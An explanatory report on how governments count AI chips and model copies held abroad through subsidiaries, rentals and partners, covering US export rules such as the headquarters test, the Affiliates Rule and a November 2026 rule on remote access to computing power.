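# Tracking AI models and computing power held abroad by allies, subsidiaries and partners

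## What is held abroad, and why official counts miss it

Tracking AI holdings abroad means finding out how much computing power for artificial intelligence (AI), and how many copies of AI models, a state or company can use in other countries through subsidiaries, business partners and allied governments. Officials want these figures for export control and for regulating AI developers, and researchers have proposed agreements between rival states that would depend on them. The figures are hard to establish because the machines may be in one country, belong to a company from a second and be used by a customer headquartered in a third. Each country mostly records only its own part.

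The Chinese technology group Alibaba, for example, has a Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, which made agreements for computing services with Megaspeed International. Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, buys servers containing chips from the American firm Nvidia and rents out their use. Under such agreements, the customer rents computing power from the foreign data centres that house the chips rather than buying the chips, according to Mint's *Nvidia Blackwell’s $3.6 billion deals*, which draws on internal Megaspeed documents that Reuters reviewed. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, rented 18 megawatts of capacity from the landlord DayOne, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *DayOne cuts ties with Megaspeed Malaysian unit following US chip curbs*.

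Four governments might be expected to know about this chain. Singapore holds ownership papers that The Straits Times' *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via S’pore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* used to trace Apex's ownership to a holding company in the Cayman Islands and then to Alibaba. Apex's own accounts describe its business as "providing procurement activities". Malaysia's company records show that in June 2024 Speedmatrix pledged computer and network equipment as security for its obligations to Apex. Company registers don't record who uses a machine, though. Malaysia's trade ministry told reporters in June 2025 that servers with AI chips were not controlled goods under Malaysian law, Fortune (2025) reported. In November 2026 its minister was still urging Nvidia to name its Malaysian buyers, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through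 Malaysia* (2026).

US export rules cover Nvidia's chips anywhere in the world, but as late as March 2026 shipments to Malaysia usually needed no licence, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*. In most cases, then, Washington would have received no licence application naming the end user. China has authority over the parent company, and both Chinese and American law oblige companies to give their governments data wherever they store it, as *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) points out. Even the Megaspeed documents do not identify the final users. On 23 November 2026 Washington put Megaspeed and Apex on a trade blacklist over the possible diversion of equipment to unauthorised users. Alibaba disputes the listing of Apex and denies any diversion of chips in breach of US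 restrictions, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

### What there is to count

An AI chip is a processor built for large-scale AI work, such as Nvidia's H100 or the B200 from its newer Blackwell generation. Compute is the processing capacity of these chips, which developers use to train and run AI models. Training is the long calculation that produces a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned from data. Inference is running the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks. The weights fit in a set of files, and anyone with those files and enough chips can run a copy of the model.

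A model's training compute is the number of FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, used to train it. US export law instead measures the speed of the hardware, using total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. Aggregate TPP is the sum over many chips. A US rule of November 2026 on rented computing sets the threshold at an aggregate TPP of 12 million. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that this equals about 750 H100s.

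A threshold in TPP applies to computing capacity, even if the machines stand idle, while a threshold in FLOP applies to a completed piece of work, regardless of how many machines or countries shared it. At full speed, 750 H100s would perform about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days, and half as many would need twice as long. In practice, they would perform a good deal less, since chips in a training run spend time waiting for data and for one another.

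Remote access means using chips over a network, usually by renting them, without possessing them. In colocation, a data centre supplies space and power to tenants who own the machines. Both can occur in a single hall when a company like Speedmatrix rents space from a landlord and supplies computing power to customers the landlord may never meet.

### Four kinds of holding

Chips that a foreign subsidiary owns are the easiest to describe. A US rule from October 2023 requires a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world to a company if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The aim was to stop firms from obtaining through subsidiaries and branches what they could not buy at home, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023).

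For three years, that test did not cover rented chips. ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, has leased H100 servers in Malaysia from Aolani Cloud since February 2025. The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*, citing a Wall Street Journal article, reported that Aolani planned to add some 500 Blackwell systems for ByteDance, about 36,000 chips. That is 48 times as many chips as the 750 H100s above, and each is faster. Nvidia replied that the export rules were designed to allow such clouds outside controlled countries. Aolani said that it follows all the rules and that its customers neither own the chips nor have claims over them. By contrast, the Speedmatrix pledge gave a customer, Apex, a claim on equipment if Speedmatrix failed to meet certain obligations, so Apex could have ended up with the machines.

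Governments arrange some placements with foreign partners. According to The Decoder, in 2024 the United States made the Emirati AI company G42 sell its stakes in Chinese firms, including ByteDance, as a condition of keeping its access to Nvidia chips and securing a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft. A supplier state that sets such terms knows from the start who the partner is, which it does not know for most rentals. What it learns later depends on what the partner has agreed to report. Trusted partners can also face less paperwork. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that US rules now require a licence for advanced chips going to the United Arab Emirates but exempt transactions that involve only certain preapproved entities.

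A developer may also supply a model to an allied state or its armed forces by giving them a copy of its weights. The developer keeps the original, and a copy stored on the ally's existing servers does not add to the count of exported chips. In January 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which placed export controls on the weights of certain advanced models whose developers keep them private. BIS never enforced the framework and formally withdrew it, including the control on weights, in November 2026. Other laws, such as those on military goods, may still apply to a particular transfer, but they do not create a register of copies.

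### How holdings escape the reports

Most reporting duties end at the border. They usually rest on what international lawyers call the territorial principle, which lets a state regulate what happens on its soil or has substantial effects there. Under the nationality principle, a state may also regulate its own citizens and companies abroad, so a government could use it to demand figures from a company's foreign data centres. To estimate how much the nationality principle would cover, Richardson and colleagues compiled a list of 775 existing and planned data-centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States and looked for each operator's nationality. American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% by investment value, which the researchers used as a stand-in for computing capacity. Chinese companies operated 8% of projects and 5% by value. The researchers could not identify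 an operator for 53% of the projects, which made up 36% of the value.

The American share is a rough estimate. The data come from public reports and end in the third quarter of 2024, so they miss much of the recent construction. The searches also began with a question about "sovereign compute projects", which favours projects that governments have publicised, and the researchers expect that they undercounted Chinese operators. The finding about missing operators is more reliable, because the researchers looked for them in press reports, government announcements and industry databases and still could not identify them in half the cases. A state with a legal right to information can make little use of it if it does not know which company to ask.

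Other published counts go by location alone. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) maps the regions where the largest cloud companies offer AI chips to the public, and separates countries that host chips suited to training from those whose chips are more useful for running models. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports 225 cloud regions run by such companies, of which 132 have AI chips. Those 132 are in 33 countries, 24 of which have the means for training. A host state can use such a map to see what is on its territory, but not whose orders the operator follows. A count limited to the largest cloud companies also omits smaller suppliers like Megaspeed or Aolani.

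Reporting duties also apply to a single legal entity, while a corporate group may have dozens. Nscale, a British cloud company, gave ByteDance access to more than 2,000 B200 chips in Norway through a contract with a Singapore subsidiary, Spring (SG) Pte Ltd, which accounted for 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Morales (2026) reported in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips through Norway* that Nscale's filing for a US share listing did not mention ByteDance directly, and that a supporting document listed Spring only as a significant customer. A reader of the filing would also have needed the Singapore company register to learn who had access to the chips.

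Sales figures have the same weakness. Nvidia billed more than a fifth of its sales to buyers in Singapore, but chips shipped there made up less than 1% of its revenue, a senior Singaporean official said in February 2025 (Fortune, 2025). A group may run its purchasing from one city and its data centres from another, so the gap is not evidence of smuggling. But anyone who counts chips by the buyer's address will attribute many to Singapore that are somewhere else.

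Layers of contracts hide the end user from a data centre's landlord. A colocation landlord knows its tenant and how much electricity the tenant draws, but it has no need to know the tenant's customers, and the tenant has commercial reasons not to name them. If a customer resells the capacity or buys it for an affiliate, even the owner of the chips may have only an intermediary's name on file. A government that surveys building owners will therefore learn how much electricity tenants draw, but not who uses the computing power or for what.

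### Compute providers as a point of oversight

The company that sells the computing power is better placed to answer. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments use compute providers as intermediaries, much as they use banks against money laundering and airlines for passenger checks. A provider would protect the models on its machines from theft, keep records of customers and usage, verify who the customers are and what they report, and in some cases cut off those who break the rules. The proposal also covers companies that supply their own computing power, so a developer could not avoid the rules by calling its use internal.

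A provider already has billing data and basic technical data on how customers use its hardware. Heim and colleagues argue that it could probably use these to work out how much compute a customer consumed and whether the work was large-scale training or running a model. It would need access to the customer's code and data to tell what data went into training or whether the developer had carried out a particular safety test. Heim and colleagues assessed feasibility but did not run a trial, and they concede that customers might disguise their workloads and that AI work could move to countries with laxer oversight. Such moves are the more serious problem for tracking holdings abroad, because a provider in a third country will keep these records only if its own government, or a supplier it depends on, requires it to.

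Under pressure from Washington, suppliers have begun to insist on customer checks. In January 2026, BIS published a licence condition for certain chip exports to China that requires the recipient to screen its customers and prevent remote access by unauthorised parties (Federal Register, 2026). Landlords do not see everything their tenants do, but they can evict them. DayOne told its lenders that it would end its contracts with Speedmatrix within 90 days, and The Business Times reports that another landlord, Bridge Data Centres, removed Megaspeed from its Malaysian sites in February 2026.

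### Three settings in which the count matters

Export control has working rules. It aims to keep capability from particular users, so officials need to know who is behind a buyer or renter but don't need a worldwide total. The rules on ownership by subsidiaries date from 2023. The rules on renting date from November 2026, when BIS extended the ultimate-parent test to computing power supplied from foreign data centres (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

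Domestic AI-safety law covers what a model can do and whether its developer has tested and reported it. Chips abroad matter here because regulators largely rely on developers' own statements, which are harder to check when a model is trained in a foreign data centre. The United States tried to use cloud providers for this purpose through Executive Order 14110 of 2023, under which they were to identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues pointed out that the order did not cover domestic customers. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

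An agreement between rival states to limit AI development would need the most complete count, since each side would want assurance that the other had not placed computing capacity with an ally or a friendly company. No such agreement exists, and rules for counting under one have only been proposed. The 36,000 chips planned for ByteDance in Malaysia would be hard to assign under such rules. An export-control official only has to establish that the user's parent company is Chinese and that the capacity exceeds the threshold, and a safety regulator need not act until someone trains a model there that its law covers. But negotiators would have to decide whether the chips belong in China's total, Malaysia's, or that of the United States, whose companies designed them and whose government can stop the supply of more.

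## Deciding whose holdings count: location, ownership and control

An attribution test is a rule for deciding which state or company a set of chips is counted under, and the choice of test changes the totals. A test based on location assigns the 36,000 chips planned for ByteDance to Malaysia, while one based on ownership assigns them to Aolani Cloud, which rents them out. Only a test based on remote use, which BIS added to US law in November 2026, assigns them to ByteDance.

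### What each test looks at

Location is the easiest fact to establish. A count by location includes every chip on a country's soil, whatever the owner's nationality, and the host state can send inspectors to check it. The evidence is shipping papers, customs entries and the address of the data centre, plus some proof that the machines are still there, since an owner can move them. This method leaves out everything a country's companies hold abroad, and the host's total may include machines it has no right to use.

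Export rules often start from location because every shipment has a destination. In November 2026 BIS began requiring a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a heightened risk of diversion. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS exempted recipients that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. So even under this rule, a supplier needs to know where the recipient or its ultimate parent is based, as well as where the chips are going.

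A direct ownership test assigns machines to whoever holds title to them. Invoices, asset registers and loan documents can establish title, and the test works well when a large company buys in its own name. But a group can set up a new company for each data centre, and the test then treats that company as the owner without looking at its parent. Speedmatrix would count as a Malaysian owner, although its parent is in Singapore. Title can also change hands without any machine moving, as it might have done under Speedmatrix's pledge to Apex.

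A headquarters test traces ownership up to the ultimate parent and goes by the location of that company's head office. It gives the same answer for a whole corporate group, even if a subsidiary is registered in Singapore or there is a holding company in the Cayman Islands, like the one between Apex and Alibaba. The test works less well for joint ventures and for firms with many small shareholders, which may have no single parent. It also requires evidence from company registers in several countries, and a Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times points out that foreign governments have no obligation to help Washington trace ownership.

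A control test attributes holdings to whoever can direct the owner's decisions, for instance by appointing most of its directors or through a management contract. It covers companies that a minority shareholder runs. It also requires more private evidence than any other test, such as shareholder agreements and voting pacts, which companies seldom have to publish. Because control is a matter of degree, two investigators with the same documents may disagree.

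In its chip rules, BIS uses control more for record-keeping than for licensing. The licence for data centres that rent out computing power depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered. But suppliers must also look for "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in Macau or the arms-embargoed countries, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026). BIS expects suppliers to keep records of the data centre's own checks for such ownership or control, according to the National Law Review.

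### The headquarters requirement in US law

The American headquarters test for chips took effect on 17 November 2023 and covers companies with a head office or ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. When BIS amended its chip rules in April 2024, it used the phrase "wherever located" for the same companies (Federal Register, 2024). Under that amendment, BIS would presume approval for some buyers headquartered in the United States or allied countries, subject to a new condition about who held a majority of them, according to Mondaq's *China Semiconductor Export Regulations, Episode V* (2024).

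Doubt arose because BIS moved the requirement from one part of the regulations to another. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) gives the history. In 2023, BIS wrote the requirement as an end-user control, which depends on who receives the chips. In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's framework for licensing AI chips worldwide, moved the requirement for the most powerful chips to a section based on destination. Four months later, under President Trump, BIS announced that it would not enforce the framework. Exporters then had to work out whether BIS would still enforce the headquarters requirement, which was now in the same section as the framework.

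If it had, Chinese subsidiaries would, oddly, have needed a licence for the weaker chips but not for the strongest ones. This is because, as Baker McKenzie (2026) points out, BIS had never moved the requirement for a less sensitive class of advanced chips.

The framework also remained law until BIS repealed most of it in November 2026. *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a 12 May decision by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that Commerce had taken none of the steps needed to repeal it. Commerce "announced" a rescission in one version of its announcement and "initiated" one in the other. GAO concluded that the policy of non-enforcement was a rule that Commerce had to submit to Congress. So for a year, exporters had to infer from a press release which parts of a valid regulation BIS would still apply.

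On 31 May 2026, BIS answered that the 2023 requirement still applied everywhere outside the United States, and that the policy of non-enforcement did not extend to companies with a head office or ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. In June, BIS added in its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) that the guidance covers servers and other equipment containing the chips. BIS did not settle whether a company can have more than one ultimate parent, a question lawyers have asked since 2023. Baker McKenzie notes that BIS prolonged the debate by writing "ultimate parent companies" at one point in the guidance.

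### Chips that moved before the guidance

It is unclear how many chips Chinese subsidiaries bought between May 2025 and May 2026. Newspapers repeated a figure of "hundreds of thousands", which came from one unnamed person in the chip industry. Reuters described this person as having deep knowledge of the supply chain, in a report that the South China Morning Post carried as *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments*. Asia Times later attributed the figure to "industry estimates", but cited the same Reuters reporting.

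The published accounts give no method for the estimate and no list of buyers. Even 200,000 chips would be more than five times the number planned for ByteDance's cluster in Malaysia, so a flow of that size should have left traces in server makers' sales and data centres' electricity use. Unless someone checks the estimate against such data, it is one insider's opinion that the flow was large.

Nvidia's account is hard to reconcile with large direct sales. *The U.S. is closing a loophole that let Chinese firms buy Nvidia* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that a company official told Reuters the Commerce Department had already informed Nvidia of the licence requirement by letter. The official said Nvidia had therefore been unable to ship such chips, according to Financial Express' *US closes loophole that may have let advanced Nvidia, AMD AI chips*. We cannot tell from the letter what server makers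 did with chips they had bought from Nvidia. AMD, which makes competing chips, did not answer Reuters's questions.

BIS let "bona fide operators" go on using, storing, servicing and disposing of chips already in data centres until further notice, as long as they otherwise complied with the export rules. It did not define the term, which Baker McKenzie thinks could cover several kinds of company. BIS also did not ask operators to report the chips. It only referred companies to its existing procedure for voluntary self-disclosure, so the guidance did not produce an inventory of what had moved. A pseudonymous writer in Tianjin, quoted by Asia Times, complained that the guidance also did not address chips at sea or signed orders that had not yet shipped.

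Officials and critics disagree about whether BIS closed a loophole or clarified an existing rule. The answer affects whether the earlier sales were legal. A BIS spokesperson said that the requirements had "been in place since 2023". If so, anyone who sold Blackwell servers to a Chinese subsidiary in late 2025 without a licence broke the law. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, argues that BIS created the gap by announcing that it would stop enforcing certain rules without clearly stating which ones. He says Chinese companies could then buy Blackwell chips legally, and "very likely at scale". On 2 June, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim accused the administration of letting the most advanced American chips reach Chinese companies through outdated export rules.

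Accounts of the administration's view conflict. The Next Web's *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* reports that officials feared Chinese firms had bought the chips legally. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Trump officials disputed whether there had been a gap.

The best evidence for the bureau's position predates the dispute. In January 2026 it wrote in the Federal Register that it was maintaining a presumption of denial, meaning that it would normally refuse a licence, for companies located elsewhere whose headquarters or parent was in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. It evidently still regarded the parent test as law. China's commerce ministry condemned the May guidance as an abuse of export controls, but trade lawyers saw it as more a clarification than a new curb, reports Liu (2026), in *What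 does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*

Yet BIS issued the guidance because companies had asked whether it was still enforcing the requirement. The requirement probably remained law, but for a year exporters had reason to doubt that BIS would apply it. This also left BIS's records incomplete, because a company that believed it needed no licence did not apply for one, and BIS received no application naming the buyer.

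McGuire also raised a problem that the guidance did not address. A Chinese company can design its own AI chip and pay TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, to make it, possibly through a firm in a third country. He said BIS had stopped requiring manufacturers to make extra checks on such orders. In November 2026 BIS narrowed the ways a manufacturer can show that a customer's design falls outside the strictest controls. These now depend on where the designer is located or where its ultimate parent is headquartered, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

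### The Affiliates Rule

The headquarters test ties a buyer to a country. BIS wrote another test, the Affiliates Rule, to tie buyers to companies on US blacklists, chiefly the Entity List of foreign parties that need a licence for American goods. Before September 2025, restrictions on a listed company did not extend to its legally distinct subsidiaries. The Affiliates Rule extends them to any foreign company in which listed parties own 50% or more, directly or indirectly, alone or together. The National Law Review explains that two listed companies with stakes of 30% and 20% would together reach the threshold.

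Restrictions also pass down through intermediate companies. If a listed company owns half of a holding company, and the holding company owns half of a data-centre operator, the listed company's economic share of the operator is only a quarter. The rule still covers the operator, because the holding company is a covered affiliate and owns 50% of it. Restrictions do not pass upwards, according to Holland & Hart's *BIS Expands End-User Controls Through Adoption Of 50 Percent Rule* (2025), so a parent can still buy if only its subsidiary is listed.

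If a company's owners face different restrictions, the company is subject to the strictest. The provision, quoted in Winston & Strawn's *The BIS 50 Percent Ownership Rule* (2025), applies to licence requirements, licence exceptions and the policy BIS follows when reviewing applications. A firm with two listed owners can't use a licence exception for which only one of them qualifies.

The seller has to find out who owns its customer, because government screening lists name the listed parties but not their affiliates. Mondaq's *New US Commerce Department Global License Requirements For Transactions Involving Affiliates* (2025) estimates that the rule raised the number of restricted companies from several thousand to tens of thousands. A seller may know that a listed party has a stake in its customer but be unable to learn how large the stake is, which BIS calls Red Flag 29. Before going ahead,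 the seller must establish the percentage, obtain a licence or confirm that an exception applies. A licence application must describe the steps the seller took to establish the percentage and explain why they failed.

Under the Affiliates Rule, a shareholding of unknown size would therefore hold up the sale, whereas the survey by Richardson and colleagues left projects without a known operator out of its national totals. The flag applies only if the seller knows of a listed shareholder, but liability under these lists is strict, so a seller who doesn't ask can still break the rule unknowingly.

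The rule was in force for about six weeks. BIS suspended it on 10 November 2025 under a trade truce in which China suspended its export controls on rare earth minerals. On 9 November 2026, BIS extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 to match an extension of the truce. As of late November 2026, the rule was due to return to force on that date unless BIS acted again, and the National Law Review predicted that it would remain a bargaining chip.

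Lawyers have given conflicting advice about what still applies during the suspension. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) tells exporters that the duty under Red Flag 29 continues. That is doubtful, because the Federal Register notice (2025) suspends the rule's amendments to part 732 of the regulations, and Red Flag 29 is one of them. The Treasury's 50% rule for sanctioned parties, on which BIS modelled the Affiliates Rule, remains in force.

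### Controlled foreign entities

The Affiliates Rule is based only on ownership, while the US outbound-investment rules that the Treasury issued in October 2024 consider both ownership and control. The outbound rules restrict American investment in Chinese companies working on AI, semiconductors and quantum technology, and also cover deals that Americans make through foreign companies. A foreign company is a "controlled foreign entity" if a US person is its parent. A parent holds more than 50% of the votes in the company or of the voting power on its board. The general partner of a partnership and the investment adviser of a fund also count as parents.

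A stake of exactly 50% meets the threshold in the Affiliates Rule but not in the Treasury test. A shareholder with 20% of the votes who controls most of the board is a parent under the Treasury test, but that stake alone would not bring the company under the Affiliates Rule. The Treasury test also applies its threshold to each person separately, whereas BIS adds up the stakes of all listed owners.

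The two agencies also place the duty on different parties. The Treasury requires a US parent to take all reasonable steps to stop its controlled foreign entity from making a deal that would be illegal for the parent, and to notify it of certain other deals. The parent has the shareholder agreements and knows how its directors vote, whereas a chip seller applying the Affiliates Rule knows only what it can learn from the customer and public registers. A regime for counting chips could follow the Treasury's approach and require parents to declare what their controlled companies hold abroad, though it could not compel a parent outside its jurisdiction.

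### One firm under every test

Suppose a firm headquartered in Singapore owns 1,000 AI chips in a Malaysian data centre. Two Chinese companies, both on the Entity List, own 30% and 15% of the firm. The other 55% belongs to many small investors who are neither Chinese nor on any list. The larger Chinese shareholder appoints three of the firm's seven directors and the smaller appoints one, and the four vote together by agreement.

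| Test | Whose chips are they? | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Malaysia's | Moving the servers |
| Direct ownership | The Singapore firm's | Selling the chips or losing them to a lender |
| Headquarters of the ultimate parent | Singapore's, or China's if a minority owner can be the ultimate parent | A ruling by BIS on what the term means |
| Affiliates Rule, once in force | Not covered, since the listed stakes total 45% | Another 5 percentage points in listed hands |
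| Control of the board | The two Chinese companies', jointly | An end to the voting agreement |
| Controlled foreign entity, with the Chinese companies in place of a US person | The Singapore firm has no parent | A fourth board seat for the larger shareholder |

An American exporter would need a licence to ship more chips to this firm's Malaysian site, because of the destination. If the site were in a country without such a requirement, the need for a licence would depend on the headquarters test. Lawyers could argue either that a company with no majority owner is its own ultimate parent, so the firm counts as Singaporean, or that the Chinese shareholders run the firm and are both its ultimate parents. BIS left that question open in May 2026, so a cautious exporter would apply for a licence, though one more willing to take risks might not.

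A few percentage points can decide whether the Affiliates Rule applies. If the smaller Chinese company raised its stake from 15% to 20%, the rule would cover the firm in full, even if nobody's influence over the chips had changed. With listed parties holding 45% in total, the rule would not apply automatically, but the board seats would still matter, because overlapping boards and other signs of control are a warning that the exporter must resolve before shipping, according to Mondaq's *Department Of Commerce Publishes Interim Final Rule Implementing 'Affiliate' Rule* (2025). If one of the small investors were a fund with undisclosed owners and 5% of the shares, the exporter could not rule out that listed parties held half of the firm, and Red Flag 29 would apply.

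Joint control makes chips harder to count, but it doesn't cause the same problem for export licensing, where an official can refuse a sale because of either Chinese shareholder. In a count of each company's holdings, 1,000 chips would appear as 2,000 if both shareholders declared them, and as none if each left the other to declare them. Negotiators could divide the chips by shareholding, with 300 for one company and 150 for the other, but the remaining 550 would be attributed to investors who have no say in how the firm uses them.

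## Reporting computing power rented across borders

For years, Chinese companies that could not legally buy advanced AI chips could usually rent time on them in other countries, and export officials seldom learned which companies were doing so. In November 2026, BIS issued a rule that requires suppliers and data centres to identify their customers. The rule will also give BIS new information about chips abroad, but not a full count of what Chinese companies rent.

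### Why renting escaped export control

The Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces, apply to goods, software and technology. A company may need a licence to send a controlled chip out of the United States, send it from one foreign country to another, or transfer it within a foreign country. A customer who logs in to a data centre abroad does none of these things. According to WilmerHale, BIS advised companies that the regulations did not cover the sale of computing capacity, because the provider sends the user no commodity, software or technology.

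The gap was known by October 2023, when a comment quoted in National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* said that the previous year's chip rules might give China access to the equivalent of supercomputers through rented infrastructure. That month, BIS issued a headquarters requirement restricting exports "for an entity" based in China or Macau. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that BIS did not expressly say that the phrase covered computing power delivered from chips in a third country. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, *Throwing Away the Toaster* concluded that no US export control would restrict renting computing power once the rule was gone. Anyone who had obtained chips lawfully could use them to develop AI for customers in China.

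BIS did leave a warning in place about supplying chips to data centres that train models for companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. Under a policy statement from the same month, described in Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, doing so would raise a red flag that the model might serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The supplier would then have to make enquiries, but could presumably go ahead if satisfied that the model had an ordinary commercial purpose.

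Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to rank regularly among the top ten importers of advanced AI chips, according to *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, as demand fell in China and rose among its neighbours. Data centres there supplied computing power to Chinese customers, and some of the chips probably went on to China illegally. Import figures cannot show how many chips followed each route, because they count a chip the same way whether it stays in Malaysia or is later smuggled out.

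### Chinese users in Southeast Asia and the August 2026 review

ByteDance's leases from Aolani in Malaysia and Alibaba's agreements with Megaspeed are the best-documented cases. *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips*, published by The Next Web, adds an allegation against Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which scored nearly as high on benchmarks as the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A senior White House official then accused Moonshot in a post of illegally obtaining Nvidia's best hardware and of using the same kind of chips remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. According to Bloomberg, the official had not coordinated the post with the Commerce Department. The Next Web's article includes no reply from Moonshot and does not give the evidence behind the accusation.

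All these cases offer better evidence of access to chips than of training. A lease shows that a company can use a cluster, but not what it uses the cluster for. ByteDance could use the same H100s to train a model, run one or choose videos for TikTok users. The Next Web writes that Kimi K3 showed Chinese firms could still reach Nvidia's Blackwell chips legally. That claim goes further than the facts it reports, since an accusation about hardware in Thailand does not establish where Moonshot trained the model.

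A few days after the post, BIS's enforcement arm began reviewing how Chinese AI firms access Nvidia hardware overseas, Bloomberg reported in August. Officials were drawing up one list of countries with black markets that move restricted chips into China, and another of countries where Chinese firms use the chips remotely. The second list was unusual for an enforcement office because people generally considered remote use legal. A list of countries would help BIS decide where to look, but it would not show how many chips Chinese companies rented there or from whom.

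At the time, a rule on renting computing power seemed unlikely. Commerce had shelved its own drafts, including one that would have restricted sales to Malaysia and Thailand. Three months later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a broader rule. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the agencies had disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

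### What the November 2026 rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) on 16 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, so it takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. The text makes the rule effective on publication in the Federal Register, which was on 19 November, and Morrison Foerster confirms that it took effect that day, including the part on data centres. New shipments have needed licences since then. The rule's 90-day deadline, which falls on 17 February 2027, is for data centres that were already serving restricted customers. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could still amend the rule.

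Under the new section 744.24 of the regulations, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data centre if it knows the centre is providing, or will provide, more than 12 million in aggregate TPP to companies with a head office or ultimate parent in a restricted country. The restricted countries are Macau and those under a US arms embargo, of which Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS will review applications case by case, whereas it normally refuses licences for direct sales to these companies.

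An H100 has a TPP of about 15,830, so the threshold of 12 million is equivalent to about 758 chips. The newer B200 performs about 2,250 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 36,000, so about 333 of them reach the threshold. The 2,000 or more B200s that Nscale made available to ByteDance in Norway come to at least six times the threshold, and the 36,000 Blackwell chips planned for ByteDance in Malaysia come to more than 100 times. WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low and notes that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence as a low-volume order. Because BIS fixed the threshold in TPP, it will cover clusters of fewer and fewer chips as chips improve.

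**Linked data centres.** BIS counts several sites together towards the threshold if a network connects them so that they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data "as a unified whole". It counts sites that operate separately on their own, and Morrison Foerster suggests that operators assess whether to separate the capacity that serves restricted customers. Because the count is by facility rather than by customer, a Chinese company that rents modest amounts from several unconnected operators may use a lot of foreign computing power without crossing the threshold at any of them.

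The rule covers access "to or for" a company, whether through a direct contract or an intermediary. According to Holland & Knight, it also covers a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a company in a restricted one, takes part in such training or provides that company with models. A data centre operator may therefore have to ask about its customer's customers. For example, if a Brazilian developer with no Chinese owner rents 1,000 H100s in Chile, trains a model and licenses it to a Chinese carmaker, the arrangement could require a licence even though the carmaker never uses the chips itself.

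Lawyers disagree about whether the rule covers companies that Chinese shareholders control but that have no Chinese parent. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says the licence requirement itself covers customers owned or controlled from a restricted country. Most other summaries limit the requirement to the headquarters test and mention ownership and control only among the facts a supplier must check. Holland & Knight takes a middle position, saying that a note in the rule appears to widen "ultimate parent" to include control.

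**Presumed knowledge.** In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a supplier cannot avoid the rule by lacking proof. If a data centre will not or cannot provide enough information about its checks on customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a restricted use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. The supplier must therefore get an answer, apply for a licence or give up the sale, whether the data centre is keeping a promise of confidentiality to its customers or hiding a Chinese tenant.

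A data centre may buy chips to serve European customers, then sign a large Chinese customer a year later. BIS treats that change as a transfer within the country, which needs authorisation even if the machines stay in the same racks. Whoever holds the chips is responsible, including an operator who had no part in importing them. WilmerHale notes that there is no exception for data centres run by American companies. Suppliers that ship without a licence must tell the recipient in writing that such a change would require one.

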